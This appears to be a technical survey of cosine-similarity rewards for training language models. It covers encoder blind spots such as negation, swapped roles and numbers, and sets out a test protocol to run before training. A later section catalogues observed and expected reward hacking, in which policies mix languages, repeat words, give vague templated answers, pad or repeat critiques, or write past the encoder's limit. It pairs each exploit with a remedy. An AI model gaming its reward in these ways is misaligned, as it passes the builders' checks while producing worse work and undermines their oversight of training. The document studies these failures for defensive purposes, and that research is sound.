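Most tests of encoders use triplets: a sentence, a paraphrase, and a copy edited to change the meaning. The encoder passes a triplet if the original has a higher cosine similarity with the paraphrase than with the edited copy. Triplet accuracy is the share of triplets the encoder passes, and random guessing would score 50%. When cosine similarity is used as a reward, the original corresponds to the reference answer, the paraphrase to a correct answer in other words, and the edited copy to a wrong answer that reuses the reference's wording.

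### Negation, opposites and swapped roles

A sentence and its negation share nearly all their words. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Eight of nine encoders gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95. bge-base-en-v1.5 gave the paraphrase 0.88 and the negation 0.96.

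Most sentences are easier for encoders than this one. On close paraphrases from the STS Benchmark, eight encoders scored the paraphrase above the negation 77% of the time on average, ranging from 73% for e5-base-v2 to 84% for mxbai-embed-large-v1. When Cao used pairs whose similarity people had rated only 0.6 to 0.8, the negation scored higher than the paraphrase about half the time. These encoders therefore score a negated sentence much like a loose paraphrase.

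Cao also used a harder test that combines negation with antonyms, so an encoder has to match a phrase like "not warm" with "cold". With three candidates to choose from, guessing would score 33%. The eight encoders averaged 59%, while the older all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 31%. An encoder built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, scored 82%, but another of similar size scored 59%.

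The embeddings contain part of the missing information, but it has too little influence on the cosine. Cao used 1,000 examples to learn a weight for each number in the embedding. This raised the eight encoders' average on the harder test from 59% to 75% without retraining them. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead fine-tunes the encoder on examples written by a language model, and covers both negation and hedging (the difference between "is" and "may be").

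Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, compared several kinds of sentence edit on 29 encoders. Their program turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one part of the graph and writes a new sentence from it. They kept only the new sentences that an entailment model rated as contradicting the original with more than 90% confidence. Two people checked 200 of these and found that the meaning had changed in at least 98%.

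| Edit | Invented example, from "The old baker taught the apprentice" | How often the edit scored at least as high as the true paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | The young baker taught the apprentice | 31% |
| Negation | The old baker did not teach the apprentice | 29% |
| Swapped roles | The apprentice taught the old baker | 21% |
| Detail removed | The old baker taught | 10% |
| More general word | The old person taught the apprentice | 9% |

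An encoder's rank on a general leaderboard only moderately predicts these results. Li, Michail and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.54 between their ranking of encoders and that of MTEB, a widely used collection of embedding tests.

### Wording can outweigh meaning

An encoder's performance on such tests depends heavily on how the correct paraphrase is worded. Li, Michail and colleagues took paraphrases from two datasets, one with an average word overlap of 0.9 and the other with 0.4. On a score that combines triplet accuracy with a second measure, all-MiniLM-L12-v2 fell from 0.92 on the first dataset to 0.56 on the second. Even the best encoder, sentence-t5-large, fell from 0.95 to 0.80. When a policy explains a point correctly in its own words, the reward has to score an answer more like the harder, low-overlap paraphrases.

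Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured the effect on short instructions. Reversing an instruction takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly every word. In his data, a typical reversal and its original had 72% of their combined distinct words in common, while a full restatement and its original had 6%.

He reports the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful version scores above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every unfaithful version scored higher than every faithful one. When he compared closely worded reversals with freely worded restatements, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder setup and task. He then wrote faithful and unfaithful versions with matching word overlap, and the AUROC for the same setups ranged from 0.44 to 0.82.

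Some encoders can therefore detect a reversal, but it changes the cosine less than ordinary rewording does. The unmatched comparison is more realistic for a reward, because a policy's correct answers may be worded quite differently from the reference. His test is small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap, and only one person labeled them.

Frias also audited a working system that used a cosine threshold of 0.60 to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The system accepted all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. In one, "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", with a cosine of 0.96. Weakening "must" to "should" gave some of the worst results, with an AUROC of 0 on one set of texts and 0.13 on another. Negation was close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.44. The system's encoder was among the weaker ones in the matched test,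 so a better encoder might improve these figures.

*Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tests more than 25 encoders on triplets and reports separate results for triplets in which the wrong text shares most of its words with the original. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the larger encoder in Wang, Wong and Belkin's training runs, scored 74% overall but 56% on these. The 0.6-billion-parameter version did equally well (74% and 57%). OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 39% and 16%, far below chance.

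### Numbers and units

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. In the right answer to "Who owns over 15% of the company?", an investor has a 20% stake; in the wrong answer, the stake is 5%. An encoder passes if the right answer has the higher cosine similarity to the question. Thirteen encoders averaged 54%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

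The format of the number matters a great deal to some encoders. Wang, Wong and Belkin trained with the two in this table:

| Format of the numbers | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One digit, such as 8 | 50.2% | 62.5% |
| Four digits, such as 3035 | 50.4% | 52.3% |
| Decimals such as 0.8 | 51.4% | 69.2% |
| Percentages such as 8% | 51.4% | 69.9% |

The smaller encoder stayed within three points of chance in all 18 formats. But the test may overstate the problem for a reward, because the encoder has to work out that 20 is more than 15. A correct answer usually repeats the number in the reference, which should make it easier to recognize.

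Frias's audit is closer to what a reward does, since it compares an original text with a rewrite. The AUROC was 0.16 for rewrites that changed a quantity and 0.07 for those that changed a unit, so rewrites with these errors usually scored higher than faithful ones. The audit used few texts, but together with Deng and colleagues' results, it is a good reason to have a program check numbers wherever it can extract them.

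Units can cause the opposite error. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a predicted rise in sea level, where the reference was "50–140 cm" and the model answered "0.5–1.4 m". The answer is correct, but the two texts share no numbers. Converting both to the same unit before comparing them avoids the problem.

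### One wrong fact in a long answer

The more correct text surrounds an error, the less the error changes the embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about research grants that is over 40 words long. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98, so reversing the meaning moved the embedding less than adding two harmless words did.

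That is a single pair, but simple arithmetic shows why longer answers are at risk. Imagine an encoder that averages one vector per sentence, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. An answer copies a reference of n sentences but gets one of them wrong, and the wrong sentence has a cosine of 0.9 with the original. The cosine of the whole answer with the reference is then

(n − 1 + 0.9) / n.

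With 20 sentences, this is 0.995. A fully correct answer that rephrases every sentence, each with a cosine of 0.9 to its original, gets 0.90. Real encoders do not average sentences exactly like this, and nearly all the measurements above come from single sentences. A builder who wants long answers from the policy should therefore run the test on long answers.

### Correct answers unlike the reference

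Graders often accept answers that barely resemble the reference. Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 ratings of answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, leaving out exact matches, and the raters judged 55% of the answer pairs equivalent. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022) gives the example of "the NFL" and "National Football League", which score zero on both exact matching and a count of shared words.

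When an answer shares no words with the reference, cosine similarity works better than counting shared words, but not as well as it does when some words match. Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, measured the Pearson correlation between cosine similarity and human labels on pairs of reference answers. It was 0.69 for pairs with some words in common and 0.48 for pairs with none. On another dataset, which contains answers written by models, the corresponding correlations were only 0.38 and 0.23.

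Graders also treat additions differently from omissions. One question in Bulian and colleagues' data asks why Warsaw has so many plant species. The reference is "location", and the model's answer adds that the city lies where several large floral regions meet. Graders should accept this answer because the addition is relevant. Swapping the reference and the answer would leave the cosine unchanged, but the answer would then lack important information.

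Whether a difference between two answers matters can also depend on the question. "Secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" if the question asks what type of teacher is retiring, but not if it asks who is retiring from a school. An encoder given only the two answers cannot distinguish these cases.

There is less direct evidence on length and style. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares harmless insertions with negations and finds that some encoders fail to distinguish them, and that some are highly sensitive to where in the sentence the change occurs. A polite opening or a reordered explanation could therefore change the reward even though a grader would ignore it.

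### What the answer-grading datasets show

Three datasets compare automatic measures with human judgement of answers. They date from 2020 to 2022 and contain mostly very short answers, so they are a poor guide to current encoders and long answers. The oldest, *MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020), contains human scores from 1 to 5 for 40,000 answers, typically four to nine words long.

| Dataset | Agreement between people | Comparison by embeddings | Model that takes both answers together |
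|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: 40,000 answers | α = 0.82 | BERTScore: r = 0.45 | r = 0.75 |
| Risch and colleagues: 942 pairs of English answers | r = 0.61 without shared words, 0.68 with | Cosine: r = 0.48 and 0.69 | r = 0.56 and 0.75 |
| Bulian and colleagues: 23,260 ratings | Two raters agree 92% of the time | BERTScore: 70% correct | 90% correct |

Here r is the Pearson correlation, and α is Krippendorff's measure of agreement between raters, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In Risch and colleagues' results, the human figures come from comparing two annotators with each other, while the other figures come from comparing a measure with the majority vote. The cosine's 0.69 therefore does not mean it outperformed people.

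A model that takes both answers together did better in all three. Two of these models also received the question and were trained on human judgements of answers. PrefBERT, which Li, Chang and colleagues trained on human ratings, applies the same idea to longer free-form answers.

Comparing embeddings didn't reliably beat counting shared words. In Bulian and colleagues' data, a score based on shared words classified 76% of pairs correctly, against 70% for BERTScore, which compares embeddings. Tuning the thresholds widened the gap to 83% against 71%. Any test of a cosine reward should include a simple baseline like this.

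Numerical errors are also rarer in this literature than in practice. Chen and colleagues filtered one source to remove pairs where the reference and the answer were both numbers, because an answer that differed from the reference was always wrong. Their trained scorer still gave the answer "19" a perfect 5.0 when the reference was "18".

### Why a high correlation can hide failure

Most of these figures are correlations over a whole dataset, so they reflect both how well the reward tracks differences in average answer quality between questions and how well it ranks answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of each group of answers to a question, so only the ranking within a question helps training.

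Take four invented prompts with two answers each, which people have graded from 0 to 1:

| Prompt | Worse answer: grade, cosine | Better answer: grade, cosine | Does the cosine order them correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.62 | 0.2, 0.60 | No |
| B | 0.3, 0.70 | 0.4, 0.72 | Yes |
| C | 0.6, 0.82 | 0.7, 0.80 | No |
| D | 0.8, 0.88 | 0.9, 0.90 | Yes |

Across all eight answers, the cosine agrees closely with human judgement. Four answers are out of place, each by one rank, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(8 × 63) = 0.95. The Pearson correlation is 0.98. But the cosine picks the better answer for only two of the four prompts, the number expected by chance.

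With two answers per prompt, GRPO gives the answer with the higher cosine an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference in cosine. Training on these prompts would reinforce the worse answer as often as the better one.

The figure to report is within-prompt ordering accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs in the right order + half the pairs with equal rewards) / all pairs that the graders ranked.

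Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, and pairs the graders scored equally are excluded. In groups of two, a reward with accuracy a produces a fraction a of updates towards the better answer and 1 − a towards the worse one, for a net of a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. An accuracy of 0.66 gives a net of 0.32, about a third of what a perfect reward would provide.

*MOCHA* shows the same gap on real questions. Chen and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of answers, each pair for one question, in which a small change makes one answer worse. For example, "Taylor appreciates Kendall" becomes "Kendall appreciates Taylor". They counted how often each measure scored the better answer higher:

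| Measure | Average correlation with grades | Better answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.45 | 66% |
| BERT model trained on sentence similarity | 0.68 | 67% |
| Their scorer, trained on graded answers | 0.75 | 80% |

BERTScore and the similarity model did equally well on the pairs, even though their correlations differed greatly. The word-matching metric METEOR had a correlation of 0.62 but got only 53% to 62% of the pairs right, depending on the dataset.

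These pairs are harder than most that arise in training, because Chen and colleagues wrote them to be difficult. Two answers sampled from a policy may differ much more and may be easier to order by cosine similarity. A good test therefore needs both sampled answers and deliberate edits.

### A test to run before training

The graded answers collected for calibration can be reused for this test if they include several answers per prompt, sampled from the policy with the training run's settings on prompts held out from training. For example, 200 prompts with four answers each yield up to 1,200 pairs of answers to the same prompt.

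As in calibration, graders should not see the cosines. They should get the four answers to a prompt together, in random order. Bulian and colleagues' questions work well as a form because they also record what is wrong with an answer. Graders mark whether the answer is completely different from the reference, whether it conveys at least the same information, whether it leaves out anything important and whether it adds anything misleading. The form also needs a box for correct answers that the reference doesn't anticipate, or graders will have to mark them as different.

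Having a second person grade the answers to some of the prompts shows how high the reward's accuracy can reasonably go. If two people order only 85% of the pairs the same way, a reward that matches one of them 80% of the time does nearly as well as a second person.

**Add minimally edited wrong answers.** Sampled answers may contain too few errors of a particular kind to measure. The remedy is to take a correct answer, change one fact and leave everything else alone. Following Frias's design, the builder should do this once with an answer worded like the reference and once with an answer in different words. For the bread question, the four texts could be:

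| | Close to the reference's wording | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yeast ferments the sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps as bubbles. | Microbes feed on sugar and give off CO2, while a stretchy protein network holds that gas in. |
| Wrong | Yeast ferments the sugars in the dough and gives off oxygen, which the gluten traps as bubbles. | Microbes feed on sugar and give off oxygen, while a stretchy protein network holds that gas in. |

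Comparing the two texts within a column shows whether the encoder detects the wrong gas. Comparing the wrong answer on the left with the correct one on the right shows whether wording outweighs the error. If the reward passes only the comparison within columns, adding references with different wording may help. If it fails that comparison, more references are unlikely to help, and the reward needs another encoder or a separate check.

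Someone other than the reward's builder should write the edits. Frias also tried to repair the threshold by accounting for word overlap. He fitted this version on his matched texts and tested it on two other sets. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful texts) was 0.75 on the first set. On the second, which was written in a separate session without access to his texts or code, it was 0.53, close to chance. A grader should also confirm that each edit makes the answer wrong, because changing an incidental detail may not.

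**Report by error type.** A single average can hide the failure that matters most. These results are invented:

| Test | Pairs | Ordering accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | 1,200, from 200 prompts | 0.72 | 0.68–0.76 |
| Negation | 100 | 0.74 | 0.65–0.83 |
| Swapped roles | 100 | 0.83 | 0.76–0.90 |
| Changed number | 100 | 0.52 | 0.42–0.62 |

For the edits, the interval is a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy and n is the number of pairs. This assumes that each pair comes from a different prompt. The sampled answers need another method because the six pairs from each prompt are not independent. Drawing 200 prompts at random with replacement, recomputing the accuracy, and repeating this a thousand times gives a range that accounts for this dependence.

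It is better to set the pass mark before running the test, because there is no agreed accuracy at which a reward becomes fit for use, and someone who has already seen the results will be tempted to find them good enough. Before testing his repair, Frias set a pass mark of 0.70 and predicted that the repair would pass.

For the sampled answers, a sensible minimum is for the whole interval to lie above the best simple baseline, such as counting shared words or picking the longer answer. In Chang, Kim and colleagues' comparison, picking the longer answer matched users' choices 65% of the time, so beating 50% proves little. For the edits, the reward should score the correct answer higher clearly more than 50% of the time on each kind of error that would matter in use, including when the correct answer is worded differently.

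In the invented results, the reward passes on sampled answers if the longer answer also wins 65% of the time among them, but it fails on numbers. The builder could check the numbers with a program, or leave out of the training set any questions whose answers depend on a number.

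## How models exploit the reward, and what stops each exploit

Tests before training can only use answers that already exist. Training searches for new answers with higher scores, some of which score well for reasons unrelated to quality. The table lists exploits that researchers have observed or warned about. In several cases, the reward measured similarity without taking a cosine between two texts, so they are evidence only by analogy.

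| What the policy does | Evidence | Similarity measure in that case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes two languages | Observed | Cosine with a reference, combined with BLEU | Check the script |
| Repeats words or passages | Observed in translation and image captioning | Cosine with a reference; similarity between caption and image | Penalize length or repetition; reward grammar |
| Gives vague or templated answers | Expected, with one suggestive run | Cosine with a reference | Subtract the similarity to a generic text |
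| Piles up claims | Observed in a critique model | Claims matched by a language model | Count precision as well as recall |
| Repeats a point that has already matched | Observed in a critique model, expected in agents | Claims matched by a language model; cross-encoder | Credit each point once |
| Writes past the encoder's input limit | Expected | Cosine with a reference | Use a longer window or shorter answers |

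### Mixing two languages

The most complete case comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, which trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write headlines for Tibetan news articles. A short round of supervised training on 5,000 examples first taught the model to produce text in the right script. GRPO then used the remaining data, about 90,000 examples for translation and 15,000 for headlines, with eight answers per prompt.

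The encoder was trained to give Tibetan sentences and their Chinese translations similar embeddings, so an answer can switch between the languages without lowering its cosine similarity much. Without a check on the script, the policy frequently mixed Tibetan and Chinese, though the paper gives no rate.

To discourage answers that mix languages, a small program checks the character codes in the answer. It adds 1 to the reward if the answer stays in one language and nothing if it mixes them. The researchers compared four rewards on the translation task and measured how similar the final policy's translations were to the references. Before reinforcement learning, the similarity was 0.5593.

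| Reward | Final similarity |
|---|---|
| Cosine and script check | 0.7164 |
| BLEU and script check | 0.6375 |
| BLEU, cosine and script check | 0.6175 |
| BLEU and cosine, no script check | 0.2312 |

Removing the check from the combination of BLEU and cosine cut the similarity from 0.6175 to 0.2312. No run used cosine alone without the check, so the comparison doesn't show how badly a plain cosine reward would have done.

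The drop in similarity is also odd if language mixing was reward hacking, as the paper describes it. If mixed texts had high cosines, a policy that learned to write them should have finished with high similarity, but this one finished far below its starting point. The reward's threshold may partly explain the drop. Cosine similarity added to the reward only above roughly the level the policy had reached before reinforcement learning, so once the answers fell below that level, only BLEU still separated better answers from worse ones. The result is good evidence that this setup needed the check, but weaker evidence that the policy was exploiting the encoder.

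The reward adds the two parts, with a weight of 1.5 for similarity and 1.0 for the check, so the check isn't the hard constraint the paper calls it. An answer that mixes languages can still score higher than one that doesn't. For example, with a threshold of 0.56, a mixed answer with a cosine of 0.91 has a rescaled similarity of 0.8 and gets 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.20. An answer in one language with a cosine of 0.60 has a rescaled similarity of 0.1 and gets 1.5 × 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.15.

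Multiplying the similarity by the check would close this gap, because every mixed answer would get zero. But an answer in the right language with a cosine below the threshold would also get zero, so the policy would get no more reward for it than for a mixed one. The policy would learn nothing from a group in which every answer is mixed or below the threshold, which makes the supervised round at the start more important.

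The check needs very little compute and no extra model. Its main drawback is false alarms. A Tibetan text can legitimately contain a Chinese name or a technical term in Latin letters, and a character-based rule will flag these as language mixing unless it includes exceptions for them.

### The comparison with supervised training

The Tibetan study also trained the same model on all the data using ordinary supervised training. GPT-5.2 compared pairs of outputs from the two methods, without being told which was which, and could call a tie. CMRC, a Chinese reading comprehension test, measures how much of its earlier ability each model kept.

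| Task and measure | Supervised training | Cosine reward with script check |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: BLEU | 0.6006 | 0.4519 |
| Translation: similarity to the reference | 0.8282 | 0.7164 |
| Translation: preferred by GPT-5.2 | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| Translation: CMRC average | 41.82 | 46.97 |
| Headlines: ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.3095 | 0.2530 |
| Headlines: similarity to the reference | 0.6499 | 0.6404 |
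| Headlines: preferred by GPT-5.2 | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| Headlines: CMRC average | 44.20 | 45.10 |

On translation, the cosine reward did clearly worse on every measure of the task. On headlines, it did worse on both comparisons with the reference, but GPT-5.2 judged its output better. A news article can have many good headlines, while a sentence has fewer good translations, so it makes sense that a reward that gives credit for different wording would do better on headlines.

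That preference comes from a single LLM judge, and no human readers took part. Language models handle languages such as Tibetan poorly, which was the reason for the study, so someone who reads Tibetan would need to confirm the main result before anyone relied on it.

Supervised training also reached a higher cosine on both tasks than reinforcement learning with the cosine as the reward. The reinforcement learning run was light, with a single pass through the data and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a fortieth of the supervised rate. A policy that has not raised its reward very far has had little chance to find the reward's weaknesses, so a longer run with the same reward and check might reveal exploits that this one didn't.

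The light run may also explain part of the advantage on CMRC, since supervised training made three passes at the higher rate. But both models had moved about equally far from the original on Chinese passages, with a mean KL divergence of 0.041 for the cosine reward and 0.040 for supervised training. Both models also showed some forgetting. Their average negative log-probability per token on these passages, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well, rose by 0.24 with the cosine reward and by 0.64 with supervised training.

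### Repetition and broken grammar

In 2019, Wieting and colleagues' translation systems exploited the cosine similarity reward by writing long sentences and repeating words. A length penalty mostly stopped this, although some repetition remained in Turkish.

Repeating the best part of an answer can raise its cosine similarity to the reference. Suppose a simplified encoder averages one unit vector per sentence, and an answer has two sentences, one whose vector matches the reference exactly and one whose vector is at right angles to it. The cosine is 1/√2, or 0.71. If the policy writes the matching sentence three times, the cosine rises to 3/√10, or 0.95. Repeating the whole answer would leave the cosine unchanged because the average would stay the same.

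Wang, Wong and Belkin target repetition directly. Their program finds the longest passage that occurs more than once in an answer and applies a penalty of −1 if that passage is longer than both 100 characters and a tenth of the reference answer. The threshold is therefore 100 characters for a 600-character reference and 300 for a 3,000-character one.

They added the penalty as a precaution, and training was stable without it, so their use of it isn't evidence that their policies had started to repeat themselves, or that the penalty would stop the repetition if they had.

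Under this rule, a policy could repeat the same 80-character sentence twenty times without a penalty, as long as it wrote something different between the copies. It could also repeat the point in new words. The rule may penalize program code, tables and song lyrics that repeat long passages for good reasons. A penalty of −1 is also much larger than typical differences in cosine, so when one answer in a group incurs it, the policy learns little about which of the others is better.

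A similar problem affects grammar in image captioning. CLIP embeds both images and text, so a captioning model can be rewarded for captions whose embeddings are close to the image's. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) found that models trained this way often wrote ungrammatical captions, for example with repeated words. The paper attributes this to CLIP's training, which never required it to model language. A caption that lists the right objects can match an image well even if it isn't a sentence.

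The remedy was to teach the text encoder some grammar. The researchers damaged reference captions by randomly repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling tokens. They then trained a small network on top of the encoder to estimate the probability g that a caption is grammatical, and continued training the text encoder at the same time. The new reward is

R = 2 × (similarity to the image) + g.

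Suppose a readable caption has a similarity of 0.70 and a grammar score g of 0.95, while a jumble of nouns has a similarity of 0.80 and a g of 0.10. The jumble scores higher on similarity alone, but with the grammar term, the readable caption gets 2.35 and the jumble 1.70. The jumble would score higher overall only if its similarity were more than 0.425 above the readable caption's.

A program generates the damaged captions, so nobody has to label them. But the encoder has to be trained again, which changes its similarity scores, so any threshold or calibration map fitted to the old encoder has to be refitted. The network also learns only from the kinds of damage in its training data. A fluent caption still gets the top grammar score if it describes the wrong animal.

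For an ordinary text policy, the KL penalty also helps discourage broken text, because a fluent starting model gives such text a very low probability. However, a stronger penalty also limits useful changes.

Grammar checks and KL penalties don't fix a more basic problem, which is that optimization can produce a text whose embedding closely matches that of a text with an unrelated meaning.

### Vague and templated answers

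Plashchinsky warns that a cosine reward may favor generic or templated answers that don't meet the task's requirements. The geometry of narrow embeddings makes this plausible.

A policy that often gets details wrong can earn more by leaving them out. In the earlier model, every embedding combines a shared part with an individual part. If the shared part has length 0.9, an answer so vague that its embedding consists only of the shared part, scaled to length 1, has a cosine of 0.90 with every reference. A specific answer has a cosine of 0.81 + 0.19w, where w measures how well its individual part matches the reference's, so it beats the vague answer only if w is above 0.47.

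Subtracting each answer's similarity to a generic text, as *Shaping Explanations* does, removes the vague answer's advantage. In the simplified model, the average embedding of many texts points along the shared part because the individual parts cancel out. The vague answer therefore has a cosine of 1 with the generic text, while every specific answer has a cosine of 0.90.

| Answer | Cosine with the reference | After subtracting the cosine with the generic text |
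|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.900 | −0.100 |
| Specific, poor match (w = 0.2) | 0.848 | −0.052 |
| Specific, good match (w = 0.8) | 0.962 | 0.062 |

With the remedy, the vague answer falls from second place to last, below a specific answer that is mostly wrong. An honest "I don't know" is about as generic as an answer can be, so it would probably score low too. If the policy should admit uncertainty, the builder has to reward that separately.

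In computing terms the remedy is cheap. The generic embedding needs calculating only once, and each answer then takes one extra cosine.

The evidence that policies drift towards templates is thin. Plashchinsky trained GPT-2 Large to turn a positive sentence into a negative one with a related meaning. The reward quickly rose to around 0.4 and stayed there, while the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell almost to zero. He concludes that the policy had found a family of negative rewrites that scored well and kept using them. This is consistent with drift towards a template, but low entropy can also mean that a policy has settled on good answers, and he had no human evaluation that could distinguish the two.

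### Piling up claims

When a reward counts how much of the reference an answer covers, the policy can raise its score by saying more. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. It trained a model to compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. Part of the reward depended on how well the critique matched one written by a person. A separate language model extracted and compared the points in both critiques, so this reward did not use cosine similarity.

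The first reward was recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. The model learned to produce too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

Recall had looked good before training. In one version of a test, it correctly classified 46 of 49 hand-checked critiques as sound or unsound, compared with 42 for F1, which combines recall and precision. This difference could be due to chance. The test didn't reveal the problem because none of the critiques came from a model that had learned to maximize recall.

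They switched to F1, but much later in training the model began repeating identical critiques. Its responses became extremely long, and it chose the better answer less often while its reward for critiques kept rising. To see how this exploit and the earlier one work, suppose the human critic made four points.

| Critique | Claims made | Claims that match | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
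| Ordinary | 5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Padded with many more claims | 12 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, but with each matching claim made five times | 13 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Padding doubles the recall but barely helps F1, because most of the new claims are wrong. Repetition raises the precision if the scorer counts every copy as another match. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave a reward only when F1 was above 0.5, so in this example only the repetitive critique would receive it. To prevent this, they told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first, but they give no figures on how well this worked.

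This kind of scoring is much slower than checking only which answer the model chose. For their 7-billion-parameter model, it took 113 seconds per training step instead of 2. This scoring and a second learned scorer together lengthened the whole step from 156 to 289 seconds, or to 196 seconds when scoring ran while the model generated new critiques. The researchers also had to pay for an outside model to do the scoring.

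The closest embedding analogue is BERTScore recall, which also never penalizes an extra sentence. A cosine between whole texts offers some protection, because irrelevant material usually moves the answer's embedding away from the reference. But it can still reward a policy for listing every possibility. Suppose the policy can't tell which of four claims is right, the claims' vectors are at right angles, the reference contains only the correct claim, and the encoder averages the vectors of listed claims. If the policy picks one claim at random, its average cosine is 0.25. If it lists all four, the cosine is always 1/√4, or 0.50. An answer stating that yeast releases oxygen, nitrogen, hydrogen or carbon dioxide would then earn more on average than a guess, even though it doesn't say which gas is correct.

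If the question has a single short answer, the program can require the policy to give only one answer and check it by exact match. For longer answers, a length penalty is the simplest defense, but it also discourages useful detail and may hurt performance on other tasks. In the Tibetan study, an extra reward that constrained the length of translations didn't improve their quality, and the score on the Chinese reading test fell by about 2 points.

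### Crediting each point once

A more precise way to stop repetition is to track which parts of the reference an answer has already matched. Xu and colleagues do this for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, when they credit steps of a failed attempt that match steps of a successful one. Without such a rule, an agent could repeatedly earn credit for routine actions such as walking to a cabinet.

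The cross-encoder scores each pair of steps from 0 to 1. A match of at least 0.6 earns a credit of

(M − 0.4) / 0.6,

where M is the score. A match of 0.91 earns 0.85, and five such matches with the same step would earn 4.25. Under the one-time rule, only the first counts. The total credit can't exceed the number of steps in the successful attempt, however long the failed one is.

The test of the rule used simulated household tasks and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with three training runs for each version. The model succeeded in 93.7% of tasks with the rule and 90.1% without it, with standard deviations between runs of 4.1 and 1.6 points. The 3.6-point gap is smaller than the larger deviation, so it could be due to chance. Success was lower without the rule in three of the six types of task and higher in the other three. The biggest drop was from 88.6% to 66.5%, in one of the harder types.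 These figures measure how often the model succeeded, not whether it had learned to repeat rewarded steps.

Matching under this rule took only 0.004 seconds per training step. The cross-encoder accounted for nearly all of the method's 29 extra seconds, about 10% of the training step's time. The more important drawback is a further restriction that credit may only move forward through the successful attempt. Once a step has matched a late part, no more credit can be earned for earlier parts. Xu and colleagues found that routine early steps tended to use up the available credit, so they process the steps in a different order. Success was 90.4% with the steps in their original order.

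For free-text answers, a builder could split the reference into separate claims, compare each sentence of the answer with each claim, and credit every claim at most once. The builder should drop the forward-only restriction, since a good explanation may present its points in another order. Crediting each claim once stops repetition but not padding, so the reward would still need a penalty for sentences that match no claim. This method would also need an encoder pass for every sentence, and a sentence such as "This makes it rise" may lose its meaning when encoded alone.

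The rule also doesn't make the matching more accurate. In preliminary experiments on mathematics and code, Xu and colleagues saw no clear improvement, which they attribute to the cross-encoder's inability to reliably distinguish a correct step in a derivation from a subtly wrong one. A rule that credits each claim once would still credit a false version of the claim if the wording were close enough.

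### Writing past the encoder's limit

Wang, Wong and Belkin let their policy write far more than the smaller of their two encoders could process, so the end of a long answer couldn't affect the reward. It is reasonable to expect a policy to exploit this, but no exploit has been observed.

Text after the cutoff doesn't affect the reward, so the most likely problem is that its quality declines. A worse ending doesn't earn more reward, but only the KL penalty keeps the ending good. The policy could also learn a more deliberate-looking exploit by putting a summary that resembles the reference before the cutoff. It would then get the full reward whatever it wrote afterwards.

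An encoder with a longer window can score the text that a shorter one cuts off, but it takes more compute. The larger encoder in the same experiments has about 240 times as many parameters as the small one and must process every sampled answer. Capping answers at the encoder's limit takes less compute and works well for short texts. The Tibetan study capped its translations and headlines at 256 tokens. On questions that need a long explanation, a cap either cuts answers off or trains the policy to leave things out.

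### Tying similarity to a checked outcome

Each remedy so far addresses a particular exploit. Where a program can check part of the result, the builder can also limit the gain from any exploit by rewarding similarity only when that part is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues did this with their critique model, which got no reward for its critique if it chose the wrong answer. When they removed this condition, the model's results stagnated or declined late in training. Across the seven benchmarks in their comparison, the scores average 62.8% without the condition and 63.4% with it (the paper prints 64.8%, which doesn't match its own scores). The final difference was small, so the stronger argument for the condition is that training stayed stable for longer.

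Xu and colleagues use a looser version, in which steps in a failed attempt can earn credit for similarity. This credit doesn't affect the part of the advantage that depends on success or failure, so a failed attempt still counts as a failure however many of its steps match.

Neither version helps when every outcome in a group is wrong. The strict condition then gives no reward for similarity, and the looser one has no successful attempt to compare the failed ones with. Both also need an outcome that a program can check, which many free-text questions don't have.

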